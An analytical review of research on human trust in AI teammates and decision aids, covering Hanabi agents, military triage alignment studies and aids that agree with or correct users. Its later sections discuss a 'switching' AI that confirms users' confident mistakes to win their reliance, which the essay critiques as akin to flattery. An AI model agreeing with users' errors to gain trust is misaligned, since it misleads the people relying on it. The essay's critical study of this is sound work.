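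Siu and colleagues asked about trust in two ways and got different results. When people compared the two agents directly at the end, they said they trusted SmartBot more. But after each game they had also rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and those ratings did not differ significantly between the agents. Their ratings of whether the agent was a reliable teammate did not differ significantly either.

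Direct comparisons may be better at picking up small differences, because people don't have to decide what a 4 out of 7 means. But they can also suggest a difference that isn't there. Someone who has just said she preferred playing with SmartBot may say she trusted it more without considering trust separately. The study is therefore good evidence that people preferred SmartBot, but weaker evidence that they distrusted Other-Play.

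Trust sometimes rises with the score. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an experiment with 119 people, teams scored higher with an adaptive agent than with either of two others, and people trusted it more than one of those two. But people can also win with a partner they don't trust. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that players won 13 of 21 games with an AI teammate and still gave it low ratings for trust and satisfaction. Those who won reported more team cohesion than those who didn't (2.82 against 1.94). With only 21 games, this is weak evidence that winning improves people's opinion of a partner without necessarily making them trust it.

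The warmth measure in Coins may be the closest of these measures to trust. It combined ratings of how "warm" and how "well-intentioned" the agent was, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call good intentions towards oneself benevolence. People who judged an agent as badly intentioned were right to expect that it would take their coins. Disliking a partner that exploits you is hard to separate from distrusting it, and people have good reason to do both in a game where a selfish partner makes them lose points.

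### When hints are true but hard to read

Another objection is that a partner is less reliable for people who can't understand its play, however well it plays with others. If so, a low rating from them reflects reliability as well as taste. Someone who keeps losing lives because she misunderstands her partner's hints has a good reason to trust it less.

Fukushima and colleagues tested part of this idea with records of 2,040 games that 228 people played with three AI agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will interpret them. The computer picked an agent at random for each game.

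| AI partner | Expected failures, from literal hints | Actual failures | Failures just after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 30.8% |

These figures cover only the cards that people played. By their literal odds, the cards were about equally risky with each partner, but people failed about twice as often with Outer. Two players made more than half of the plays, which could have distorted the averages. But all 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer beat the literal odds by more with Full.

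People playing with Outer averaged only 2.9 points, compared with 12.1 with Intentional, under rules that reduce the score to zero after a third mistake. Yet Outer would seem a careful and informative partner if tested alone. It almost never failed when it played its own cards, because it nearly always waited until a card was certain to fit. Its hints were also true, and ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand than the other agents' hints did.

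Part of the problem was that Outer's hints pointed to playable cards less often, 44% of the time compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. People may have read its hints as instructions to play, or may have had worse cards to choose from after a hint. The game records don't include trust ratings or show what people were thinking, but they do show that an AI's own error rate can be a poor predictor of how well a person will do with it.

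This objection therefore seems right about Outer. A player who trusts it less than Intentional is well calibrated, because its hints help her less. The missile game's aiming agent made consistent errors that a player could correct for, but Outer's hints contain no errors to correct. The player has to learn how Outer chooses its hints, or ask a designer to change how it chooses them.

The objection is less convincing for Other-Play and the Ignorant agent. People disliked Other-Play but didn't score significantly lower with it, although its confusing hints may have lost them points that its skill elsewhere won back. People rated the Ignorant agent's intentions as no harder to understand than the other agents', and its teams scored well. Its main drawback was that the person's own score was lower with it than with any other agent.

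Whether people should trust the Ignorant agent depends on what they want from the game. People who care only about the team's score can rely on it to do more than its share, but those who also want to contribute can correctly predict that it will keep taking their targets. Mayer and colleagues told participants to maximise the team score, but the participants' choices suggest that many also wanted to contribute usefully to it.

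## Medical triage decisions with no agreed right answer

Hanabi players could see how many points they had scored even when they disliked their AI partner, but triage, the choice of which patients to treat first, often has no such score. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya et al., 2025) gives the example of the 2017 concert shooting in Las Vegas, when a nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds and a small team had to decide quickly how to use its limited resources. Two good doctors could agree about every injury and still choose different patients, because one wants to save as many people as possible and the other wants to treat the patient closest to death first.

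An AI's reliability is hard to define when a triage decision has no agreed right answer, because the right choice depends on the decision-maker's priorities. The *In the Moment* programme, run by the US military's advanced research agency, DARPA, tests whether people are more willing to delegate these decisions to an AI that decides as they would. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) uses "trust" to mean this willingness to delegate, which is closer to reliance. In the programme's experiments, people rate their trust in a decision-maker and separately say whether they would delegate to it.

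### The attributes

The researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes, or priorities that lead people to choose differently in the same situation. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four such attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | What someone with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Favours patients who are not to blame for the situation |
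| Affiliation focus | Favours patients with closer ties to their own unit |
| Personal safety | Protects themselves when treating patients is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for other casualties |

For example, a medic with a high merit focus would treat the victim of an attack before the injured attacker. Other studies in the programme used "volume of life" (how strongly someone prefers to save as many people as possible) and "quality of life" (how strongly they favour patients who are likely to function well afterwards).

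An AI that shares a medic's attributes has what earlier sections called preference match. A single choice reveals little about this match, because the same priority can lead to different choices as the situation changes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. She may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough of the others are safe.

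### From a medic's answers to an alignment score

Researchers measure these priorities with short scenarios, called probes, that each force a trade-off. In one, the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Picking an option that saves more people indicates a higher volume-of-life score.

The researchers first tried summarising each person with a single number. Alignment scores then clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, even when they had designed the AI's decisions to match perfectly. An average also hides differences in style, because a medic who always takes the middle course and one who switches between the extremes can both average 0.5.

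Cohn and colleagues therefore represent a person as a probability distribution, which shows how often she makes choices at each level of the attribute. They compare her distribution, P, with the AI's, Q, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two distributions. KL(P‖M) measures how far P is from M by summing p × log₂(p/m) over all possible choices, where p and m are a choice's probabilities under P and M. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

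Suppose a medic saves the larger group in 80% of probes and treats the most critical patient in the other 20%. An AI with the same percentages has a divergence of 0 from her, one that splits its choices evenly has a divergence of 0.07, and one that reverses her percentages has a divergence of 0.28. Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives an alignment score, so the AI with the opposite priorities still scores 0.72. This score doesn't mean that the AI and the medic agree 72% of the time.

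The medic and the AI can have a divergence of 0 and still never agree. This happens if each saves the larger group in half of the probes, but never in the same ones, because their distributions are then identical. To get around this problem, the researchers later collected answers from a larger group of people and worked out how likely someone with a given priority is to make each choice on each probe. They can then infer a new person's profile from her choice on each probe, as well as from how often she leaned each way.

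Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario. Their experiments used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next, so the profiles are rough. They still seem to capture something stable, because McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the probes predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality simulation, including the order in which they treated patients.

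### Giving an AI a medic's priorities

Researchers can give a language model a set of priorities without retraining it. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves. They asked the model for five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones. To imitate a person with a high score, they counted each "high" answer as a vote for the option it chose and each "low" answer as a vote against the option it chose.

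They tested this with small models from 2023 on 62 triage scenarios, in which cognitive scientists had labelled the options as high or low on an attribute. Before alignment, the best model, Llama 2 13B, picked the option that fitted the target about half the time. With instructions and voting, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones.

The software company Kitware now uses a different method for the programme. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which describes the method, sets targets between 0 and 1. Suppose a medic's target is 0.2 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation. An option rated 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation is off by 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 in total. Another, rated 0.6 and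 0.2, is off by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the AI chooses the second option.

Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, a model may still strongly favour avoiding one over the other. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, deciding which patients needed emergency care, identified only 42% of the emergencies and referred 8% of the other cases. In effect, it put saving resources well ahead of safety, although no one had told it to. Plain instructions about how to weigh the two kinds of error changed the behaviour of capable models. If no one specifies these priorities, the team is relying on whatever priorities the model picked up in training.

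### Results with military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They first measured each participant's attributes. Each participant then saw decisions from three AIs and rated their trust in each. One AI was set to the available target most similar to the participant, another was set to the least similar target, and the third was a baseline.

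Trust correlated with alignment, at 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute (p = .002) and 0.23 when it matched them on several (p < .001). When people had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, to raise this preference from 60% to 85%.

A correlation of 0.22 means alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22²). In a random pair of ratings, the decision-maker with the higher alignment score would have the higher trust rating only about 57% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. This weak relationship may seem inconsistent with an 85% preference.

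The two figures are compatible because people use rating scales differently. Some give nearly every AI a 4 and others give nearly every AI a 2, which adds variation unrelated to alignment. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and people rate the aligned AI 0.45 points higher than the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in that gap. Alignment then explains about 5% of the variation in ratings, yet 84% of people rate the aligned AI higher. A forced choice records only which AI a person prefers, not by how much, so a small but consistent preference produces a large majority.

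McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75 for delegation, meaning that each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned AI by 2.75. An increase of one unit would raise a 50% chance to 73%. They don't say how large a unit is, so it's hard to compare the odds ratio with those from other studies.

The 85% figure measures which AI the medics preferred, but not whether they would have delegated to either. In Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, participants could refuse all three AI advisers. They did so 12% of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. Some of the medics who chose the aligned AI might likewise have preferred to make the decision themselves.

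We also can't be sure that people were responding to a match with their own priorities. If nearly all medics ignore which unit a patient belongs to, the misaligned AI will nearly always be the one that favours some units over others. Everyone may distrust it for that, even the few medics who do the same. The baseline AI might also have seemed strange to almost everyone, because the gap in alignment between it and the aligned AI was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores. A better test would show each medic one AI that matches her and another that matches a colleague with different but reasonable priorities. If she preferred her own match, it would be less likely that she was just favouring the AI most people approve of.

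### Earlier rounds and a British trial

In an early study, the programme's dry run, 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics rated decision-makers who varied in how they weighed volume of life and quality of life. Alignment didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues thought there had been too few probes and that participants often couldn't tell what trade-off they faced. For the next study, they added estimates of how severe each patient's injuries were and showed participants the options the AI had rejected as well as the ones it chose. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not reliably for quality of life. After the researchers recalculated the scores using the larger group's answers, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

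These changes all had sensible reasons, and noisy measurements do hide real relationships. But when researchers revise their scores after seeing a weak result, they are more likely to get a positive result by chance. The results from the 64 military staff are stronger evidence because they involve other attributes.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) later ran trials with the same methods at two bases in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the procedure but reports no results. Medics gave their own answers on a computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed decisions from an aligned or misaligned "medic" and judged whether they would delegate to it.

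The British participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were rating a human or a machine. This keeps general attitudes to AI out of the ratings, but it also means these studies measure trust in an anonymous decision-maker. Knowing that the decision-maker is a machine could raise or lower that trust. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions, and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI, partly because it seemed less likely to act in its own interests.

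### Agreement and explanations among civilians

Smith and colleagues ran a simpler pilot for the programme with 263 people who had no medical training, recruited through Reddit and Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Each person made a series of triage decisions and then saw what a "synthetic decision maker" did in similar scenarios. For instance, both might decide whether to treat a child who would have a better quality of life afterwards, but the child's injuries would differ between the two scenarios. The alignment score was 1 if the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one. The score therefore measured agreement on a type of case and didn't use a profile of the person's priorities.

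Even people with no expertise to defend put more trust in a decision-maker that made the same choice they did (odds ratio 1.87, p = .02). For example, if 40% of people would rate a decision-maker favourably when it chose differently, about 55% would do so when it chose the same.

The pilot also varied explanations. Some participants saw the reasons for each decision automatically, some had to press a button to see them, and some got none. In the paper's statistical model, neither interaction between agreement and explanations was significant (p = .89 and .36), so the model doesn't support the abstract's claim that explanations had the greatest effect when the AI already agreed with the participant.

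If anything, the estimates suggest that explanations matter more for trust when the decision-maker disagrees with the participant. Compared with putting explanations behind a button, removing them cut the odds of a higher trust rating by about 36% when the decision-maker disagreed, but only about 10% when it agreed. That would make sense, because people need a reason more when someone makes a choice they wouldn't have made. But the data are too uncertain to establish this, since even the 36% reduction wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

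### Should an AI copy its user's priorities?

Suppose the programme is right that people trust an AI more when it shares their priorities. Whether they should is a harder question.

When experts disagree about whom to treat first, an AI that shares a medic's considered priorities will serve her goals better than one that doesn't, so it deserves more trust by Lee and See's definition. She may also have to answer for what the AI does while she is busy with another patient. On this view, a high alignment score is a reason to trust the AI, which is roughly how Turek hopes to use the score.

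Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related case for AI that reasons as its users do. They asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AIs for 16 kinds of task. Most people preferred an AI with human-like reasoning for five of the tasks, including medical allocation and military targeting. However, they described this AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", so a participant could choose it without wanting it to share her own quirks.

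The main objection is that some priorities are bad. Hu and colleagues define fairness as valuing people equally whatever their group, identity or past actions. When the target is low fairness, their accuracy measure counts favouring a friend or a member of one's own group as correct. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a target, but it means an AI can have a perfect alignment score and still treat patients unjustly. If a medic who favours her own unit trusted such an AI to do what she wants, her trust would be well calibrated by Lee and See's standard, but that would not help a wounded soldier from another unit.

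Some triage decisions do have a right answer. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so putting a comrade ahead of a patient who clearly needs help sooner is wrong. Dstl avoids this conflict by asking about affiliation only when the injuries are comparable, but an AI that learns a preference from those cases could also apply it when one patient's need is clearly more urgent.

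Medics seem to make a similar distinction. According to research that Keswani and colleagues cite, medics are willing to delegate to colleagues who accept more or less personal danger than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignore group membership often won't delegate to colleagues who favour their own group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI may need both flexible and fixed constraints.

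The best answer to the objection seems to be to let an AI match its user on how much danger to accept, or on when to search for more casualties, within limits set by the medical service. The service would decide how to treat enemies and members of other units, and every medic's AI would follow the same rule. Some medics would trust the AI less as a result, which would be acceptable. A programme that judged its AIs only by how many people delegated to them would have no reason to accept that loss of trust. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, recognise that researchers need to evaluate whether aligned systems are better as well as whether users trust them more.

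A medic's profile records what she chose in a few difficult scenarios, so it may include priorities that are acceptable but that she would reject on reflection. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, over a quarter of people thought it essential that an AI for allocating kidneys or driving a car decide as they would "with sufficient time and information". Designers could get closer to this by showing a medic her profile before an AI acts on it. If she sees that she tends to favour her own unit, she may want to change that habit rather than pass it on to the AI.

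People may want less similarity from an AI that advises them than from one that acts for them. Park and colleagues asked whom people would consult about a dilemma, and then whom they would use for new tasks. Between the two questions, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their decision. A medic with time to think may learn something from an AI that argues for choosing a different patient. But if the AI is acting for her while she treats someone else, she has no chance to hear its argument and overrule its choice.

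An AI that shares a medic's priorities can still be bad at medicine. It may miss internal bleeding or misjudge who will survive the journey to hospital. People often delegate to doctors whose priorities differ from theirs because the doctors are more skilled. These experiments don't show how much skill medics would give up for a closer match in priorities, because the researchers varied the AI's priorities but not its medical skill. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI aligned with human goals will often have to detect and counteract people's excessive trust in it. An aligned triage AI could do this by telling the medic when it is unsure of a diagnosis, even if she would have chosen the same patient.

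## Decision aids that agree with people and decision aids that correct them

Most questions that people take to a decision aid have a right answer, unlike the hardest triage decisions. But people may learn it too late to judge the aid, or never. A college, for example, can't find out how the applicants it rejected would have done. People in this position tend to judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer. They then assume that an AI that disagrees is wrong.

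### Three experiments on speed dating

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested this by asking people to predict whether a real speed dater wanted a second date with their partner. For each date, participants read 22 facts, such as the couple's ages and how attractive the dater found their partner, and made a prediction. Then they saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

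In the first experiment, 301 people judged 30 dates and never learned which predictions were right. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20, but most had been wrong about six of them. This let Lu and Yin build three models that each got 14 of the 20 right but agreed with the pilot majority on 8, 14 or all 20.

All three models made the same predictions for the last ten dates, which people felt unsure about. People whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than people whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation (p = .004). They also rated their model as more accurate, competent and trustworthy, and tended to follow it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. The extra reliance was unwarranted, because the three models were equally accurate.

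In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. People with the 80% model then relied on it more than people with the 50% model did, and earlier agreement with the model made no significant difference to reliance overall. Among people with the 80% model, those who had agreed with it more often rated it as more competent and reliable but followed it slightly less, although the difference in following was not significant (p = .166).

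Lu and Yin suggest that people who kept disagreeing with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. Arithmetic supports this. If a model got 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions right and a participant disagreed with it on 10, she got between 6 and 14 right. If she disagreed on only 4, she got between 12 and 20 right.

The third experiment, with 402 people, kept the planned amount of agreement the same and varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on dates they felt sure about reduced people's later reliance on it if they had mostly agreed with it on other dates they felt sure about, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed with it on dates they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure about most of a task may not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts the few things they do know.

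This last result is less certain than the others. The amount of agreement still differed between groups, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on at most eight of the first 12 dates. Dropping people because of what they did during an experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 74% of cases: 72% where both are right (0.8 × 0.9) and 2% where both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1). An AI that is right only 60% of the time would agree with the person in 56% of cases (48% + 8%). In this example, more agreement points to a better AI.

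If α is her accuracy and q is the AI's, the general formula is:

agreement = αq + (1 − α)(1 − q) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)q

Each extra point of AI accuracy adds 2α − 1 points of agreement, or 0.6 points in this example. She can also estimate the AI's accuracy from how often she agrees with it. If she agrees 74% of the time, its accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.6, or 90%. Agreement is more informative when she is more accurate, so it makes sense for her to look at questions she feels sure about, as long as she really is better at them. She also needs plenty of questions. With only 20, there is about a one in seven chance that the 60% accurate AI would agree with her at least as often as the 90% accurate one.

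If she is right only half the time, 2α − 1 is zero, and she will agree with every AI about half the time, however good it is. If she is right 40% of the time, she will agree less often with the better AI, in 42% of cases with the 90% AI and 48% with the 60% AI. Few people do worse than chance over a whole subject, but they may on a set of misleading questions, like the six dates that most people confidently got wrong.

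It is probably more common for people to overestimate their own accuracy. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 80% of the time. She will agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in 58% of cases. If she uses that agreement rate and her believed accuracy to estimate the AI's accuracy, she will get about 63% and wrongly conclude that the AI is less accurate than she is.

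Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem. The table shows how often a person who is right 80% of the time agrees with each AI, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes overlap as little as possible | Independent mistakes | Mistakes overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 80% |

An AI that is right 60% of the time and repeats all of a user's mistakes agrees with her more often than an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of hers. An AI could easily repeat her mistakes if it learned from the judgements of people like her. She can't detect this overlap by counting agreements, because a shared mistake looks the same as a shared correct answer.

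### Equally accurate aids that make different mistakes

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They first had 305 people predict speed-dating outcomes, guess whether someone in a photo was over 21, or predict whether a defendant would reoffend. They used the results to build human-like aids, which failed on cases most people got wrong, and complementary aids, which failed on cases most people got right.

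Another 596 people then used one of these aids, or one with random errors, on 50 cases. They rated human-like aids as more useful and predictable than complementary ones, and estimated that they were about 6 percentage points more accurate. When an aid contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% if it was complementary.

Even so, the complementary aid changed more decisions than the human-like one, because it disagreed with people much more often. People's first answers differed from the human-like aid's in 26% of cases and from the complementary aid's in 57%. They switched to the aid's answer in about 11% of all cases with the human-like aid and 15% with the complementary one. Their accuracy improved slightly more with the complementary aid, although this difference was only just significant.

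People were also better at telling good advice from bad when it came from complementary aids. According to a regression in the paper, when a human-like aid contradicted them, they accepted its advice about 47% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. For complementary aids, the figures were about 36% and 12%. This is probably because complementary aids make their mistakes on easy questions, where people can see that the aid is wrong.

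Participants learned the right answer after each of the first 25 cases, and then learned the aid's overall score, but still rated the human-like aids as more accurate. This partly conflicts with Lu and Yin's second experiment, in which people relied on a known score instead of agreement. One difference is that these participants could see a complementary aid fail on questions that almost everyone finds easy, and they may have found such failures hard to forget.

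The gap between 43% and 26% also overstates the effect of similarity. A human-like aid usually gives the majority's answer, so people who disagree with it are often in the minority and may already have doubts, whereas a complementary aid often contradicts answers that nearly everyone gives. Lu and Yin avoided this problem by giving everyone the same advice on the last ten dates, so their first experiment is clearer evidence that past agreement makes people follow later advice.

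### A model of reliance that depends on agreement

If people rely on an AI only after it has agreed with them, a developer may have to choose between an AI that agrees with them and one that helps them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* They use "alignment" to mean only that the AI agrees with the person's answers, not that it matches her preferences.

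In the model, a person gives her own answer when her confidence is above some threshold, whatever the AI recommends. Below the threshold, she follows the AI with probability r and otherwise gives her own answer. The probability r is the share of confident cases in which the AI agreed with her. If the AI agreed with her in 60% of those cases, she follows its advice 60% of the time when she is unsure.

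Suppose she feels sure about 50 of 100 cases and gets 45 of them right. She is unsure about the other 50 and would get 30 of them right without help, for a total of 75. The table compares three AIs.

| AI | Agrees with her when she is sure | Right when she is unsure | Team's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 60% | 90% | 84 |
| Agreeing | 100% | 70% | 80 |
| Switches between the two | 100% | 90% | 90 |

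With the complementary AI, she follows its advice in 60% of the unsure cases. The team is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of them, or 39 cases. Adding the 45 cases she gets right when confident brings the total to 84. She always follows the agreeing AI when unsure, but its advice is worse. An AI that could agree with her as the agreeing AI does and give advice as good as the complementary AI's would do better than either.

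### Why a single model has to compromise

Amin and colleagues prove that a single model can't fully achieve both goals under certain conditions. They consider a model whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers. One setting of these numbers produces the least disagreement with the person when she is confident, and a different setting produces the fewest mistakes when she is unsure. They then adjust the model in whichever direction reduces disagreement fastest, and calculate how much its performance on unsure cases worsens for each unit of improvement in agreement. They show that this cost, T, satisfies:

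T ≥ [λ / (2α − 1)] × (d_c / d_a) × (−cos φ)

Here d_a and d_c are the model's distances from the best settings for agreement and for complementarity. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses increase, and −cos φ is positive when reducing one loss increases the other. The constant λ depends on how sharply the two losses curve, and α is again the person's accuracy, this time in confident cases.

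As the model nears the best setting for agreement, d_a shrinks towards zero, and T grows without limit if the two goals still conflict. This happens because almost no agreement is left to gain, while each further adjustment still worsens performance on the unsure cases. The factor 2α − 1 comes from the agreement formula. When the person's confident answers are close to guesses, learning to match them is very different from learning the truth, so the conflict gets worse.

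The proof covers a simple type of model and assumes that answers are yes-or-no and that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. It also doesn't rule out a single system that does both jobs. A large enough network that could tell when people are sure could learn to behave one way in those cases and another way in the rest, which is in effect what a switching system does.

Amin and colleagues build their decision aid from two models, one trained to match people's answers where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are not. In the ideal version, the system knows how confident the person is and picks the model accordingly. In the practical version, it picks whichever model is more confident in its own prediction. They prove that this shortcut reduces team accuracy only slightly under certain conditions, mainly that the model trained to agree is always the more confident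 one when the person is confident.

### Results without live users

The first evaluation simulated college admissions. In one group of applicants, test scores were a better guide than school grades to who deserved a place, and the simulated evaluators were confident and usually right. In the other group, grades were the better guide and the evaluators were less confident. Switching between models was more accurate than using one model, especially when the two groups were similar in size and needed very different rules.

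However, the single model received only each applicant's scores and grades, while the switching system also received the applicant's group. Under the default settings, the right decision depends on the group for a third of all possible combinations of score and grade. If the groups are the same size, any model without this information must get about half of those cases wrong, or about a sixth of all applicants. Much of the switching system's advantage therefore comes from the extra information, and a single model with the same information might do as well.

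The second evaluation used WoofNette, a set of photos of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. Each AI advised simulated people on 4,054 test images. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without advice.

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
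| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching, knows the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching, uses the models' own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The person did worse with the agreeing AI than alone. Under the model's assumptions, she came to rely on it because of the easy objects, and it then misled her about the dogs. The practical switching system beat the standard AI by 6.0 percentage points and the best single model by 4.2. Amin and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 9% and 6%.

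The switching AI alone was right 82.6% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more often than the team it advised. A person who copied it would have done better than the simulated person, who ignored it whenever she felt sure. The system therefore doesn't produce a team that outperforms both its members, which is the usual aim of complementarity.

Both evaluations used simulated people rather than live users. Amin and colleagues simulated their mistakes and confidence using 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 WoofNette images in a pilot study. The simulated people responded to advice exactly as the reliance model predicts. The results therefore show that switching helps if real people respond this way, but the evaluations did not test whether they do.

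The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tests the model only roughly, because its figures include cases where people felt sure. Participants agreed with human-like aids in 74% of cases and with complementary aids in 43%, a gap of 31 points, but their willingness to accept a contradiction differed by only 17 points. These results suggest that reliance increases with agreement less steeply than the model assumes. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that it may hardly increase at all once people know how accurate the AI is.

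### Agreeing now in order to correct later

A switching AI may mislead the people it helps. Its agreeing half learns to repeat their confident answers, including the wrong ones. In the example with 100 cases, it would confirm all five of the person's confident mistakes. She would then rely on the other half partly because a designer had built the AI to agree with her, though she could not judge the quality of its advice from that agreement. Chatbots that flatter their users raise a similar worry.

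Her reliance would be justified here because the complementary half is good, but the same method would work just as well for a designer whose second model was poor or served someone else's interests. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that people could use findings like theirs to encourage overreliance on low-quality aids. Lu and Yin say that nudging people into relying blindly on an AI would be unethical and even dangerous.

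A defender of switching could reply that people's confident answers are mostly right, so most of the agreement is honest. The model also implies that a confident person will ignore a correction and rely on the AI less afterwards. If so, staying silent about five mistakes she would have made anyway is justified by the better decisions she makes when she wants help.

Suppose the AI instead gave the right answer in all 50 confident cases, so that it agreed with her on 45 and contradicted her on 5. By the model's rule, she would then follow its advice in 90% of the unsure cases, and the team would get 43.5 of the unsure cases right instead of 45. If she ignored every correction, the team would get 88.5 cases right overall, only 1.5 fewer than before. If she accepted three of every ten corrections, the team would do equally well with either AI, and if she accepted more, it would do better with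 the honest one.

The 30% threshold doesn't depend on how often she is confidently wrong. In this example, each contradiction reduces the team's correct answers in unsure cases by 0.3, because the AI is 30 points more accurate than she is there. Accepting 30% of the honest AI's corrections makes up for this loss. Participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accepted between 26% and 43% of all contradictions, though people would probably accept fewer when they feel sure. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than one who is unsure and orders another test, which would favour the honest AI.

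The reply therefore works only if people almost never listen when they feel sure, which is an untested assumption in the model. It also assumes that designers must win reliance through agreement. Lu and Yin's participants stopped using agreement as their guide after learning the AI's accuracy, so openly telling people how accurate an AI is may also win their reliance. Lu and Yin suggest that designers have an AI explain why it disagrees when it contradicts a confident person.

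Another approach helps people judge whether they or the AI is more likely to be right about each case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried this on a task in which people predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their system infers a person's decision rules from a few of her predictions and lets her correct the rules. It then estimates how likely she is to be right about a new case by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers. Finally, it compares this estimate with the AI's chance of being right.

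In an experiment with 293 people, using these estimates led to more appropriate reliance and better team performance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. One version displayed both estimates to the user. The others were less open and changed how the system presented its advice, partly by exploiting people's tendency to anchor on a recommendation they see first. Displaying the estimates best answers the objection, because the user can see why she should defer to the AI or trust herself.

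### When people correct the AI

Many AI systems also ask their users to correct them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, studied how giving this feedback changes people's view of an AI. In all three experiments, the AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, although some participants believed it was learning from their feedback.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which an AI had tried to draw boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. In every group, estimates of the AI's accuracy fell between the first round and the third. People who fixed the boxes were more likely to say that the AI had got worse.

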